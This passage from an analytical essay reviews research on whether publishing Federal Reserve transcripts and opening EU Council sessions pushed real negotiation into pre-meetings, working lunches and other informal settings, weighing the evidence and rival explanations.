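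If participants negotiate elsewhere, the formal meeting must still be able to ratify the result without much discussion. If its approval is a formality, they can do all the negotiating elsewhere. If it includes people who missed the pre-meeting, or members willing to reopen the question in public, only some deals will survive. Part of the discussion may then have to stay in the formal meeting, because members can't get the necessary votes without it.

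Finally, the chance that the audience finds out about the concession has to be low. In the illustration, the informal deal stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 50%. People may be much less deterred from meeting privately if the audience would learn only that the meeting took place. In Swank and Visser's model, the public knows about the pre-meeting and is suspicious of the united front, but members still attend because the public can't find out which of them disagreed.

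## How did the Federal Reserve's policy meetings change when transcripts became public?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, offers an unusually good test of these models because it has near-verbatim records of its policy meetings from years when members thought nobody outside would read them and from the years after they learned otherwise. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year, mainly to set a target for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. When every seat is filled, nineteen people take part in the discussion. Seven are governors, who work in Washington and are nominated by the US president and confirmed by the Senate. The other twelve are the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, appointed by their banks' boards with the governors' approval. Only twelve of the nineteen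 vote at any one time: the governors, the president of the New York bank, and four of the other presidents in rotation.

### The transcripts in the archive

From the mid-1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but only after typing a nearly complete transcript of each meeting, and they kept copies in an archive that members did not know about.

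In 1993 Congressman Henry B. Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to become more open, angry that it told the public so little while sensitive information leaked to the markets. On a conference call on 15 October, as the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) prepared for the second of two hearings before the House Banking Committee, most FOMC members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Their chair, Alan Greenspan, was at first evasive about the transcripts with the House committee. As the pressure grew, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year lag. It made no immediate promise about future meetings, but Hansen and colleagues report that publication of those transcripts looked very likely from then on. A subcommittee had recommended it by July 1994, and the FOMC formally adopted the policy on 2 February 1995.

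Greenspan had warned the House committee against making transcripts public. He said that members tested ideas on one another, rejected many of them and often changed their minds, and that they could not do this if their half-formed notions would soon become public. He feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He also predicted that members would talk one-on-one beforehand, or arrive with final positions, and use the meeting merely to announce what they had already agreed. Researchers have tested the warning about sterile meetings much more thoroughly than the one about private talks.

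The episode makes a good natural experiment because the pressure to open the records came from Congress rather than from a change in the committee's own discussions, and because most members were surprised to learn that the transcripts existed. A few members knew earlier, but Hansen and colleagues found similar results when they left out four who had learned of the transcripts before October 1993. The five-year lag before publication makes this a mild test, since Greenspan was worried about remarks that would "soon" become public.

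### Did members disagree less?

Formal votes reveal little about disagreement on the FOMC, because members usually support the chair's proposal in the end. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found that between 1970 and 2008, 22% of the recommendations members voiced in discussion differed from the final decision, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The economist Ellen Meade therefore used the transcripts to record whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate.

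Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to compare what members said before and after the change, across 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after the change, which is consistent with the conformity effect.

Iaryczower and colleagues found the same decline in a longer sample of 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. They counted a member as disagreeing if the interest rate she recommended differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point, and they controlled for forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the change. Their rate of disagreement then fell by about 10 percentage points, while the rate among regional presidents fell by only 2 to 4 points, depending on the statistical model used.

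Comparing meetings before and after the transcripts became public cannot show that publication caused all of this. Growth was steady and inflation low for much of the 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about. Statistical controls for economic conditions help, but they probably miss some of what made one meeting more contentious than another.

### How the discussion changed

Hansen and colleagues looked for changes in the whole discussion, not only in dissent. They used transcripts of the 149 meetings that Greenspan chaired between August 1987 and January 2006, and focused on two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, staff present a forecast and members give their own views of the economy, which they usually prepare over several weeks. Greenspan tended to say little here. He spoke first in the policy discussion, proposing what to do about interest rates, and the other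 members responded. Hansen and colleagues expected the discipline effect to appear mostly in the economic discussion, where preparation matters, and the conformity effect in the policy discussion, where members had a clear position to agree or disagree with.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat began by counting words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure what members talked about, they used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur together. The researchers choose how many topics it should find, in this case 40, but not what the topics should be about. In an earlier version of the work, one topic's most likely words included "core", "CPI" and the stem of "inflation", so they labelled it the inflation topic (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2015, *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile*). A word can belong to several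 topics, which is useful because "growth" may refer to the economy in one statement and to wages in another.

The program also estimates how much of each contribution concerns each topic. One member's remarks might be 40% about inflation and 25% about trade, for example. Hansen and colleagues used these shares to measure how widely each member's remarks ranged across topics, how closely her topics matched the committee's average, and how much time she spent on data. They also used Meade's records to identify the topics members discussed when they disagreed with Greenspan, and then estimated each member's probability of not dissenting from those topics. This measures agreement only indirectly, because it depends on the topics a member discussed and not on the interest rate she recommended.

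The topic model was trained on all 149 meetings, but the estimates of what changed cover only 1989 to 1997, four years on either side of the change, and the 19 members who were serving when it happened. In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements, or about one fewer per meeting, and asked 29% fewer questions. This suggests members were delivering longer prepared remarks and responding to one another less. They also used many more numbers in both discussions.

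Some of these changes may have nothing to do with members' reputations. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, and removing a few short interjections would lower the count of statements. Also in 1993, the economist John Taylor published an influential paper on monetary policy, which may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans because career concerns should generally make newcomers respond more strongly to publication, while an economic shock or a new editing policy should affect both groups about equally. They measured experience as years of work anywhere in the Federal Reserve system and compared each member with her colleagues at the same meeting and with her own average.

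The table below shows the average change for all members and how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years of experience. Figures are percentages of the average before November 1993, and parentheses mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 10% level.

| Measure | Economic discussion, all members | Economic discussion, newcomers relative to veterans | Policy discussion, all members | Policy discussion, newcomers relative to veterans |
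|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words | +9.5 | (+0.5) | +29.9 | (+17.3) |
| Statements | (−10.0) | (−6.4) | −15.7 | −33.7 |
| Questions | (−2.5) | (−3.3) | −29.4 | −52.1 |
| Numbers | +53.2 | +48.1 | +44.6 | +77.8 |
| Time on data topics | (−0.7) | +24.3 | (−1.2) | (+5.6) |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | – | – | (−1.3) | +3.5 |

In the economic discussion, newcomers cited more numbers and spent more time on data. Their choice of topics also moved further from the committee's average, by 1.4% to 7.0% relative to veterans, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured similarity. These changes are what one would expect if newcomers were studying harder between meetings and bringing information their colleagues didn't have.

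After Greenspan made his proposal, newcomers spoke up less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to a narrower set of topics. Their estimated probability of dissenting fell relative to that of veterans, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as conformity.

The decline in statements and questions seems to me the most reliable of these findings, because it appears in both comparisons and holds in most of the checks. The evidence on dissent is weaker. When Hansen and colleagues replaced their estimated probability with Meade and Stasavage's direct record of voiced dissent, they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. When they used 70 topics instead of 40, the estimate also fell from 3.5% to 1.3% and was no longer significant.

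The discipline effect is also in some doubt. As a check, Hansen and colleagues pretended that the change had happened in October 1990 and repeated the analysis on meetings from before the real one. They should have found no effect, but the estimate for the use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5%, almost identical to the 48.1% for the real change. The fake estimate was not statistically significant, and Hansen and colleagues attribute it to noise. But it is too imprecise to rule out that newcomers were already becoming more quantitative before anyone told them about the transcripts. Time spent on data topics showed no such pattern in the fake test, though the result for data topics nearly disappeared when the researchers used a different run of the topic model.

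The comparison also can't detect an effect that is the same for everyone. If publication made all nineteen members equally cautious, newcomers and veterans would change by the same amount and the estimated difference would be zero.

### Were the better-prepared members worth listening to?

If newcomers prepare more but speak less freely, their colleagues might learn either more or less from them than before. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence. They count a member as influential if her colleagues later discuss the topics she discussed, and more so if those colleagues are influential themselves. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way.

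They measured influence within a meeting by comparing a member's topics in the economic discussion with everyone's topics in the policy discussion. They measured it across meetings by comparing her topics in one policy discussion with her colleagues' in the next. The second measure matters because, according to former governor Laurence Meyer, decisions often took shape over at least two meetings.

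Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans. Their influence on the committee rose by 1.8% to 6.7% within meetings, depending on the measure of similarity, and by 0.8% to 5.5% across meetings. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues emphasise this last result because the committee rarely, if ever, adopted a policy that Greenspan did not favour.

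They argue that if conformity had outweighed preparation, newcomers' remarks would have become less informative and colleagues would have had less reason to take them up. Since the opposite happened, they conclude that the effect on preparation was at least as important as the effect on conformity. They don't claim that monetary policy improved as a result.

Conformity could make a newcomer look influential. If she starts copying Greenspan's topics in the policy discussion and he returns to them six weeks later, her remarks will resemble his later ones more closely even though she has not influenced him. Copying is a less plausible explanation for the increase in measured influence within meetings, because newcomers' topics in the economic discussion had moved away from everyone else's. But the within-meeting evidence that they influenced Greenspan himself is thin, since only one of three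 estimates is significant even at the 10% level.

Iaryczower and colleagues also judge publication favourably, using a different method. In their model, each member tries to recommend higher rates in a boom and lower rates in a recession, but she has imperfect information and her own leaning towards high or low rates. She also wants outsiders to think her competent and unbiased. By comparing recommendations before and after 1993, they estimate how much each member cares about her reputation and how she would have acted under different rules.

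One model-based study finds that when transcripts are published, members make correct recommendations more often in recessions and less often in booms. Publication does more good than harm overall if the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, mainly because members suppress their own leanings. Regional presidents had usually wanted higher rates than governors did, and the two groups moved closer together after the change. On this account, some of the disagreement that disappeared came from bias, and losing it helped the committee. But this conclusion depends heavily on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was correct.

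The same data suggest that some members were speaking to an audience at home. After the change, presidents' recommendations depended more on unemployment in their own districts. The estimates imply that a president whose district's unemployment rate rose from 3 percentage points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it would go from recommending an interest rate 0.14 points higher than the committee's choice to recommending one 0.14 points lower. Before the change, there was no significant relationship between district unemployment and recommendations. Presidents may have wanted their districts to see them as attentive, even though the transcripts would not be published for five years. Iaryczower and colleagues also calculate that larger differences between regional economies lead to more policy errors when deliberations are public, but have no effect when deliberations are secret.

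### Did the debate move out of the meeting?

Fewer questions and longer prepared statements could mean that the real debate had moved elsewhere, or that members had become cautious and no debate was happening elsewhere. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know what members did before the meetings.

Swank and colleagues argue that part of the FOMC's deliberation moved to pre-meetings, as their model predicts when meetings are open. They rely on Meade's records of dissent and on accounts by two former governors, Meyer and Alan Blinder. Meyer wrote that Greenspan visited governors in the week before an FOMC meeting, explained how he saw the economy and told them which way he was leaning. The visits helped him make sure he had the votes. Later he used the governors' Monday meeting, held the day before the FOMC met, for the same purpose instead. Meyer thought the Monday discussion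 was a "much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepackaged presentations.

This is good evidence that governors discussed interest rates seriously outside the formal meeting, but much weaker evidence that they did so because of the transcripts. Blinder joined the Board in 1994 and Meyer in 1996, so neither could compare what he saw with Greenspan's habits before October 1993. A chair who wants to win a vote has a reason to visit colleagues beforehand whether or not the transcript will become public. Swank and colleagues also caution that publishing transcripts after five years was only a small step towards openness, so their model probably overstates the effects of publication.

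Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings explain their results. They note that the FOMC voluntarily adheres closely to the Sunshine Act, a 1976 law on open meetings in federal agencies, although it keeps its own meetings closed. The Act prohibits a pre-meeting of the whole committee. Staff and former members told them that the committee takes its formal meetings very seriously, and in the transcripts members discuss how to notify the public that a meeting will start a day early. Hansen and colleagues accept that Greenspan talked to governors individually, and they can't rule out other conversations between two members. But they think such conversations are much more likely among the governors, who share a building, than among the presidents.

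They therefore repeated the analysis without any governors except Greenspan. If private talks among governors had produced the results, they should have weakened, but most became stronger. The decline in newcomers' statements in the policy discussion, relative to veterans, grew from 34% to 60%, and the decline in their questions grew from 52% to 81%. One finding disappeared, as newcomers among the presidents did not bring significantly different topics to the economic discussion.

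This test shows that the changes in newcomers' behaviour were not confined to governors. It can't show that debate stayed in the room, because it excludes the governors, who had the best opportunity to talk elsewhere. It also doesn't remove the governors' influence on the presidents. If Greenspan and the governors had already settled on a rate on Monday, a president who arrived the next day would have had less reason to argue about it, and his silence would still appear in the data.

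Iaryczower and colleagues' comparison of governors and presidents is more suggestive. Voiced disagreement fell more than twice as much among governors, who could easily meet beforehand, as among presidents. Displacement would produce this pattern, but Iaryczower and colleagues attribute it to the typical governor caring more about her reputation than the typical president does. Their model doesn't include pre-meetings, so if governors resolved their differences on Monday and agreed in public on Tuesday, this would probably appear in the model as a stronger concern with reputation.

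The transcripts can't settle the question, because a member who was persuaded over lunch, a member who is afraid to object and a member who agrees may all use the same words in the meeting. They do provide some evidence about one informal setting, the conference calls that the FOMC sometimes holds between meetings. It held 16 calls that included discussion of monetary policy in the four years before the change but only 5 in the four years after. The debate therefore doesn't seem to have moved into these calls, although staff kept records of many of them, so they were a poor way to avoid leaving a record. Meyer recalled that Greenspan's assistant made appointments for the visits to governors, so appointment diaries from before and after October 1993 could show whether the visits became more frequent.

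## Did negotiation in the EU Council move to lunch as its meetings opened?

Researchers who study the Federal Reserve have transcripts of its formal meetings but very little record of what members said to one another beforehand. By contrast, documents from the Council of the European Union often note that ministers stopped for a meal and what they discussed over it, but the minutes of the formal session can be very thin. In late 2012, for example, agriculture ministers debated payments to farmers in public. The minutes record that the Council "held a policy debate" on a technical point about environmental conditions and agreed to continue in December, but not what any minister said.

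Each member state has one seat in the Council, and which minister fills it depends on the subject under discussion. Finance ministers, for example, meet as one "formation" and foreign ministers as another. The presidency passes to a different member state every six months. National ambassadors meet in the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper) to prepare the ministers' meetings, and more junior officials meet in specialised working groups to prepare Coreper's.

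### How the Council opened

The Council began as a diplomatic forum, and for decades the public could not see its agendas, minutes or votes, though it was never entirely secret. Brussels journalists and lobbyists could usually get a detailed account of a meeting from officials as the number of people involved in each decision grew into the hundreds, according to a history cited in an earlier draft of Kleine's study.

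Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, which made the Council's secrecy a political problem. The European Parliament and several governments were pressing for more openness, and Sweden and Finland, which also favoured it, were about to join. In December 1993 the Council adopted rules that allowed some public debates on legislation and the publication of voting records. The Council and the European Commission also approved a code of conduct promising the public "the widest possible access" to documents. But the Council's rules bound its deliberations to professional secrecy, and it could still refuse any document request in order to protect the confidentiality of its proceedings.

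John Carvel, European affairs editor of The Guardian, used the new rules within weeks. The Court of First Instance describes the case in *John Carvel and Guardian Newspapers Ltd v Council of the European Union* (1995). In February 1994 Carvel asked for minutes, voting records and preparatory reports from meetings of social affairs, justice and agriculture ministers. The Council sent him the social affairs papers but refused the justice papers because they referred directly to its deliberations. When Carvel pointed out that it had already sent him similar documents, the Council replied that it should not have, and blamed an administrative error.

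Carvel and the newspaper sued, and Denmark, the Netherlands and the European Parliament intervened on their side. In October 1995 the court annulled the refusals. It held that the Council had to weigh citizens' interest in the documents against its own interest in confidentiality, and could not refuse simply because its rules made deliberations secret. The court did not rule on the Council's argument that ministers need secrecy to change position. Nor did it recognise a fundamental right to see legislative documents, as Statewatch noted in *EU: The Guardian secrecy case decision* (1995).

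Carvel later wrote that a substantial majority of governments had wanted to withhold automatically any document that revealed a national position, while their leaders made speeches praising transparency. Two decades later, at a hearing in another case, the Council's lawyers still argued that keeping national positions secret was necessary for its "effectiveness", according to Access Info's *EU Transparency on Trial* (2013).

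In the meantime, the rules had changed a great deal. The Council set up a public register of documents in 1999. A 2001 regulation made access to documents the norm and narrowed the exceptions, although the Council could still withhold a document if publishing it would undermine decision-making. Since 2006, according to Novak, the Council has met in public when it deliberates or votes on laws it adopts jointly with the Parliament. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, requires public sessions for all draft legislative acts, and anyone can watch the sessions online.

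Kleine cites the political scientist James Cross, who found that the Council became more transparent over the 2000s, but only in its least controversial negotiations. So a count of published documents would overstate how much citizens could learn about the disputes they were most likely to care about, and ministers could keep some sensitive matters private without leaving the meeting room.

### Who attends a working lunch

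In a formal session each delegation has at least five people in the room, so the 27 member states bring at least 135, not counting interpreters or people following from listening rooms. At a working lunch each country has one seat, usually taken by the minister or, if the minister is absent, the ambassador, without advisers. The responsible European Commissioner and one senior official from the Council's secretariat also attend, which makes about 29 people. There is little interpretation and no link to the listening rooms, and nobody takes minutes or circulates papers.

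Lunches are still organised events. The presidency and the secretariat choose a topic, sometimes send out questions in advance, and check who is coming. The secretariat has a budget for the food. Some lunches are for a guest, such as a foreign minister from outside the EU, and others are for broad subjects not on the day's agenda. Many are harmless. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Forward look* (2024), for example, announced that research ministers would discuss sustainable European research infrastructures over lunch at a meeting in November 2024.

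Lunches about draft laws on the agenda are more contentious, because the treaty requires the Council to deliberate on draft laws in public. Kleine thinks such lunches arguably violate the spirit of the rule. One senior official told her that some secretariat staff are uneasy about them, while others defended them as necessary.

### Counting the meals

The data cover every Council meeting from 1990 to 2019, the informal breaks that official documents recorded, and the topics ministers discussed during them. They are available as Kleine and Huntington's *Replication Data for: Negotiating with your mouth full* (2024).

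Kleine describes in her draft how she built the original dataset, which ended in 2018. The Council's search engine could not find the word "lunch" in many older documents because they were scans. So she listed all the meetings, collected their agendas, minutes and press releases, and asked the secretariat for anything missing or restricted. She converted everything to searchable text and looked for "lunch", "breakfast" and "dinner". She counted a meal only if it included a majority of the Council's members. Breakfasts of eurozone finance ministers counted, but a meeting between the presidency and a youth organisation did not.

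The draft records 790 meal breaks in 2,270 sessions, about one for every three. There were about 14 per half-year on average, ranging from none to 27. The number of sessions hardly changed, but the share with a meal break rose substantially around 1995, 2000 and 2005, and the number of meals dropped around 2013. Kleine's published article, which uses a longer dataset than the draft, also reports a substantial increase in informal breaks, especially at lunchtime.

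The published study finds that variation in the breaks correlates with reforms that made the Council more transparent. The draft describes regressions that control for the number of meetings in each half-year, because ministers who meet more often will also eat together more often. They also control for the number of agenda items, a stand-in for meeting length, and include an indicator for each presidency, because some governments may like lunches more than others or report them more diligently.

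Kleine also asked whether ministers used informal breaks to avoid critics at home. In her draft, she concluded that the breaks were only weakly associated with domestic conflict, but gave no regression estimates for this. In the published study, she instead reports that the breaks correlate with concern about hostile political mobilisation at home, notably Euroscepticism.

Kleine doesn't appear to have simply reversed the finding. The draft described itself as incomplete and promised a new analysis with better data, and its hypothesis concerned public polarisation over the EU. The published version examines a more specific threat and draws on data including party manifestos from the Manifesto Project and Eurobarometer opinion surveys. A country can be deeply divided over the EU without having a party ready to attack its minister for each concession in Brussels. This difference in what the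 two versions measure could plausibly explain the change, though so could the additional data. The published result deserves more weight, but it would be more convincing if the link also held for the broader measure of polarisation.

### Did openness cause the increase?

If transparency requirements sent ministers to lunch, the number of meals should have risen after the reforms. The draft figures match this only loosely.

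| Change in the Council | Reported meal breaks in the draft |
|---|---|
| 1993: rules on public debates, votes and documents | Rise around 1995 |
| 1995: Austria, Finland and Sweden join | Rise around 1995 |
| 1999: public register; 2001: access regulation | Rise around 2000 |
| 2004–2007: twelve countries join | Rise around 2005 |
| 2006: public sessions on jointly adopted laws | No separate rise noted |
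| 2009: Lisbon Treaty requires public legislative sessions | No separate rise noted; fall around 2013 |

The 2001 regulation came slightly too late to explain a rise around 2000, although ministers may have begun to adapt while it was under negotiation. The video stream is a bigger problem for an account based on displacement. Cameras expose a minister more than a register of documents does, so public sessions should have had the largest effect, but the draft shows no jump after 2009 and a substantial fall four years later. Ministers may already have moved whatever they wanted to move, but the fall would still need an explanation.

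Ministers also did serious business over lunch well before 2001. European Voice (1997) reported that in January 1997 the Dutch presidency limited foreign ministers' lunches to 90 minutes and reserved them for lesser matters, so that the real work would happen at the Council table. A presidency would be unlikely to announce this unless lunches had been getting in the way of the meetings. That October, according to a news agency report that Kleine cites, energy ministers began with a long lunch and stayed there debating all afternoon. Some openness rules already existed by then, so these episodes don't refute the idea that openness moved negotiation to lunch, but they mean that the increase started from a well-established habit.

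The topics discussed at lunch are better evidence that the lunches mattered. Kleine extracted keywords from the press releases for foreign and finance ministers' meals. Foreign ministers mostly discussed highly controversial subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the wider Middle East. The releases often describe finance ministers' meals only as a discussion of the "economic situation", but trade, taxation and the International Monetary Fund also came up frequently. However, foreign ministers discuss the Middle East wherever they meet. Showing that they saved sensitive subjects for lunch would require comparing the lunch topics with those of the formal session on the same day.

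The foreign ministers' meals are also hard to explain by the opening of meetings. Over the whole period, they and the general affairs ministers had more recorded meals than any other formation, but they spend most of their time on non-legislative matters, which they can discuss behind closed doors. Video streaming can't have led them to avoid sessions that the public wasn't watching. The rules on access to documents or the fear of leaks could still have given them a reason to prefer conversations that left no written record.

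There is some evidence that the formal sessions lost substance. An official told Kleine that the Council had changed from a club with frank discussions into something like a parliament, where ministers read out prepared statements. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2005 that Alexander Stubb, then a Finnish member of the European Parliament, had said that "many of the main decisions are now taken over lunches" after EU leaders decided in Seville to hold more meetings in public. Stubb directly attributed the move to openness, but he was not at the lunches, and he sat in the Parliament, which had long pressed the Council to open up. Novak quotes another observer, Fiona Hayes-Renshaw, who wrote that transparency might have moved the real negotiations away from the cameras, but called this only a "nagging feeling".

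In *Glimpsing Behind Closed Doors*, Cross, Hoerner and colleagues used speech recognition to transcribe all the Council's public debates from 2011 to 2024, partly to estimate what share of its decision-making citizens can see. But the recordings begin after the sessions had opened, so they don't show how much the sessions changed or whether ministers used to argue more.

### Enlargement, crises and record-keeping

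Enlargement is the most obvious rival explanation, because two of the three rises in the draft figures came at about the time new countries joined. A delegate who could once hold a conversation with 11 others now faced 26, and one of Kleine's interviewees compared the room to Brussels' central station at rush hour. Rettman similarly writes in EUobserver that the Council has come to resemble a small parliament, in which informal coalitions of like-minded states matter more.

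Kleine counts enlargement as a kind of openness because it puts more people in the room who can leak. In her design, a rise in lunches after an enlargement therefore supports the hypothesis. But an enlargement is not a transparency requirement, and people in a crowded meeting would look for a smaller one even if nobody leaked. If the published correlation depends heavily on the enlargement years, it is much weaker evidence of what happens when a legislature or a regulator opens its meetings to the public.

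Crises are also a good explanation for part of the pattern. Foreign ministers met more often after the attacks of September 2001, and finance ministers recorded more meals than foreign ministers between 2007 and 2011, during the financial crisis. In 2011 the finance ministers had breakfast, lunch and dinner during a single session. A crisis produces both sensitive subjects and long days, so contested lunch topics don't rule out this explanation.

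Kleine could not find out how long the meetings lasted, and the number of agenda items is a poor substitute, since ministers can approve ten items in a minute and spend a day on one. Häge's *Council Meetings Dataset* gives the date and duration of more than 70,000 meetings of ministers, committees and working parties between 1995 and 2014. Combining it with Kleine's data could show whether ministers took more meals in sessions of the same length.

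The alternative explanation that is hardest to exclude is a change in what the secretariat wrote down, because the data count only reported lunches. Officials told Kleine that the practice of reporting lunches had not changed, but another interview suggests it may have. When all meetings were secret, an official said, it hardly mattered whether a discussion took place in the session or over lunch. Staff would then have had little reason to record which it was. Once the public could see the sessions, the difference mattered, and the secretariat may have felt it ought to mention the lunch. The news agency Agence Europe did report a few more lunches in the 1990s than appear in the Council's documents. If the secretariat recorded lunches more carefully after each reform, the number recorded would rise even if ministers ate together no more often, and controlling for the presidency or the number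 of agenda items wouldn't remove that rise.

Causation could also run the other way. Kleine suggests that some reluctant governments may have accepted the transparency reforms partly because they could keep some privacy elsewhere. In that case, private lunches helped make openness possible, and the two would rise together even if opening the meetings did not move negotiation to lunch.

The correlation shows that ministers still held private discussions after the reforms, and that they were recorded doing so more often in the decades when their formal meetings were opening. But we don't know how often they would have lunched if the sessions had stayed closed. Thirty years contain only 60 presidencies and a handful of reforms, several of which came shortly before or after an enlargement, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two with a regression.

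A better comparison is between legislative debates, which the Council's rules now make public, and other debates, many of which are not public. If cameras pushed negotiation into lunches, lunches about draft laws should have become more common after 2006 relative to lunches about foreign policy or the general economic outlook. This test looks feasible because the dataset already includes the topics, although the short descriptions in press releases would make some lunches hard to classify.

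### Ambassadors and national leaders

Besides talking over lunch, ministers who want privacy can leave a matter to Coreper or the working groups, which meet behind closed doors. Kleine reports anecdotal evidence that governments did shift some discussions there as ministers' sessions opened, and an official told her that legislative talks also take place in corridors and two-country meetings. But the ambassadors in Coreper would have prepared most of the decisions even if ministers' sessions had stayed closed. Häge's data could also show whether working groups met for longer on legislative subjects after 2006.

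During the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021, ministers met by videoconference, which did not count as an official meeting, and adopted decisions in writing. They had no lunches at which to resolve disputes, so they quickly passed more responsibility to their ambassadors, who still met in person. Openness did not cause this change, but the change suggests that if the EU abolished or televised the lunches, much of the discussion would probably move to another closed room.

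Negotiation may also have moved to the European Council, where national leaders still meet behind closed doors. The treaty denies the leaders legislative functions, but they can instruct their ministers, so they sometimes settle disputes on which the ministers are stuck. Kleine describes a summit in Porto where the dinner agenda listed an exchange of views on international issues. According to an observer she interviewed, the leaders also used the dinner to resolve some outstanding conflicts over farm policy, which allowed the agriculture ministers to move forward. The treaty restriction gave the leaders a legal reason to do this over dinner, which was not part of the official meeting.

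Leaders have become more involved. Their formal and informal meetings doubled to about eight a year, according to the European Policy Centre. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Kopp and Reh, 2026) describes how summit conclusions regularly set priorities for everyday laws. It argues that this speeds up legislation, because leaders have authority over the ministers who must agree on it. A minister may therefore send a dispute upwards when only the prime minister can make the concession. The Loop's *What The Economist magazine's coverage reveals about the European Council* adds that the magazine noticed early on that summits tempted ministers to avoid responsibility by passing problems to leaders. Ministers would have that motive whether or not their own meetings were on camera.

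Leaders also seek smaller meetings than the summit. A group that wants stricter migration policy has met privately over breakfast before recent summits and has grown to 14 of the 27 leaders, according to The Irish Times' *Barry's tea, brack and quiet deals* (2025). António Costa, the European Council's president, planned regular retreats outside Brussels with small delegations and no written conclusions, according to Table.Media's *Antonio Costa's plans, suspicion of influence peddling after election in Romania*. Summits are already closed to the public, so coalition-building and the large number of leaders must be enough to produce such gatherings. Some of the ministers' lunches presumably have the same causes.

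### Escape from accountability, or room for compromise?

If openness did move some negotiations to lunch, ministers might have gone there to avoid being held responsible by voters, or because they could no longer persuade one another in the formal session. Kleine tried to distinguish the two motives. Hostile politics at home should lead ministers to negotiate over lunch more often if they want to avoid accountability, but should make no difference if they want a better conversation.

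On that reasoning, the draft favoured the more generous reading, and the published result on Euroscepticism makes avoidance a more likely motive. But the two motives are hard to separate. A minister may believe that a compromise is good for her country and also expect a Eurosceptic party to call it a surrender. She would want privacy for the sake of the agreement, and she would want it most when that party is strong.

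Kleine's interviewees, all senior Council officials, said that lunches and other informal talks had let the Council keep reaching consensus after openness stifled discussion in the official meetings. The blog post *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) also concludes that the lunches make agreement easier. The officials know the meetings well, but they organise the lunches and can't observe how the same negotiations would have gone without them.

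In *Transparency vs efficiency?* (2016), Hagemann and Franchino found that publishing legislative records did not cause gridlock or prolong negotiations in the Council. Putting a government's position on record makes that position more credible, which lowers the risk of failure and discourages marginal amendments. This counts against the Council's old claim in the Carvel case that publishing positions would jeopardise agreement. But the finding is about published records, and ministers had a private room throughout, so it can't show that they could do without one.

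After 70 interviews, Novak thought it was incomplete to say that officials escape the rules or simply disregard them, and that they more often "convert" the rules to their own advantage. Her account of the 2013 farm policy lunch fits this fairly well, because the session was public before and after the meal, but a farmer watching it could not have learned whether his own minister had given way.

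## Has openness pushed other international negotiations into informal meetings?

EU ministers ate together long before anyone filmed them, so Kleine had to look for an increase in lunches rather than their first appearance. Most other claims that openness drives international negotiators into private meetings have the same problem. Several of the best-known private meetings began before the relevant transparency requirements, so those requirements cannot have created them.

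| Negotiation | Private setting | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US trade talks | Unrecorded calls and meetings, briefings for members of the European Parliament | Openness, in some officials' account of the calls; unclear for the briefings |
| EU lawmaking | Trilogues | Unclear, since both date from the 1990s |
| World trade talks | Green Room meetings | The private meetings |
| UN Security Council | Informal consultations | Public meetings, by decades |
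| UN climate conferences | Closed negotiating rooms | The closed rooms |

### Trade talks between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States negotiated the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) from mid-2013 until the talks stalled in late 2016. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had been legally required since 2009 to keep the European Parliament fully informed about trade talks. In 2012, the Parliament vetoed an anti-counterfeiting treaty, partly because of the secrecy surrounding it.

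The TTIP talks are a better test than the other cases because their opening can be dated. As protests against the deal grew, the member states released the Commission's negotiating mandate in October 2014. The next month the trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, announced that the Commission would publish many of its proposals and let all members of the Parliament, not just a core group from the trade committee, read confidential papers. The Commission still withheld its offers on market access, and the Americans kept their positions secret.

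In *Opening up by Closing off*, a KU Leuven study, Coremans examined how these changes affected dealings between the Commission and the Parliament. She used process tracing, in which a researcher sets out the steps by which a cause might produce an effect, decides what evidence each step should leave, and then looks for it. She drew on documents, interviews and her own observation. She proposed that openness creates extra work, that officials use informal contacts to cope with it, and that these contacts then become routine.

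Coremans found that openness created plenty of extra work. The Commission's trade department hired communications staff, translated more than 500 web pages and documents, and reviewed papers for release, including some about negotiating ideas that it might later drop. Members of the Parliament received more documents than before, and more technical ones. A Parliament official told her that members wanted enough information "but not more than they can handle".

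The EU's chief negotiator briefed members of the Parliament and answered their questions in an informal "monitoring group". The Parliament had such groups for other trade talks too, but the one for the American talks met both before and after each negotiating round, about twice as often as the others. Members could therefore tell the negotiator what they wanted before he met the Americans. Commission officials said the briefings led to better discussions in the trade committee than papers alone would have.

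Coremans concludes that these informal meetings supported transparency. That seems right for the Parliament, whose members learned more than they could have from the documents. But the public couldn't attend the meetings or read a record of them, so they were closer to confidential oversight than to openness. Participants also protected the group's informality, partly so that the Commission could share sensitive information. Secrecy from the public was therefore one of the group's purposes, even if nobody was trying to withhold information from the Parliament.

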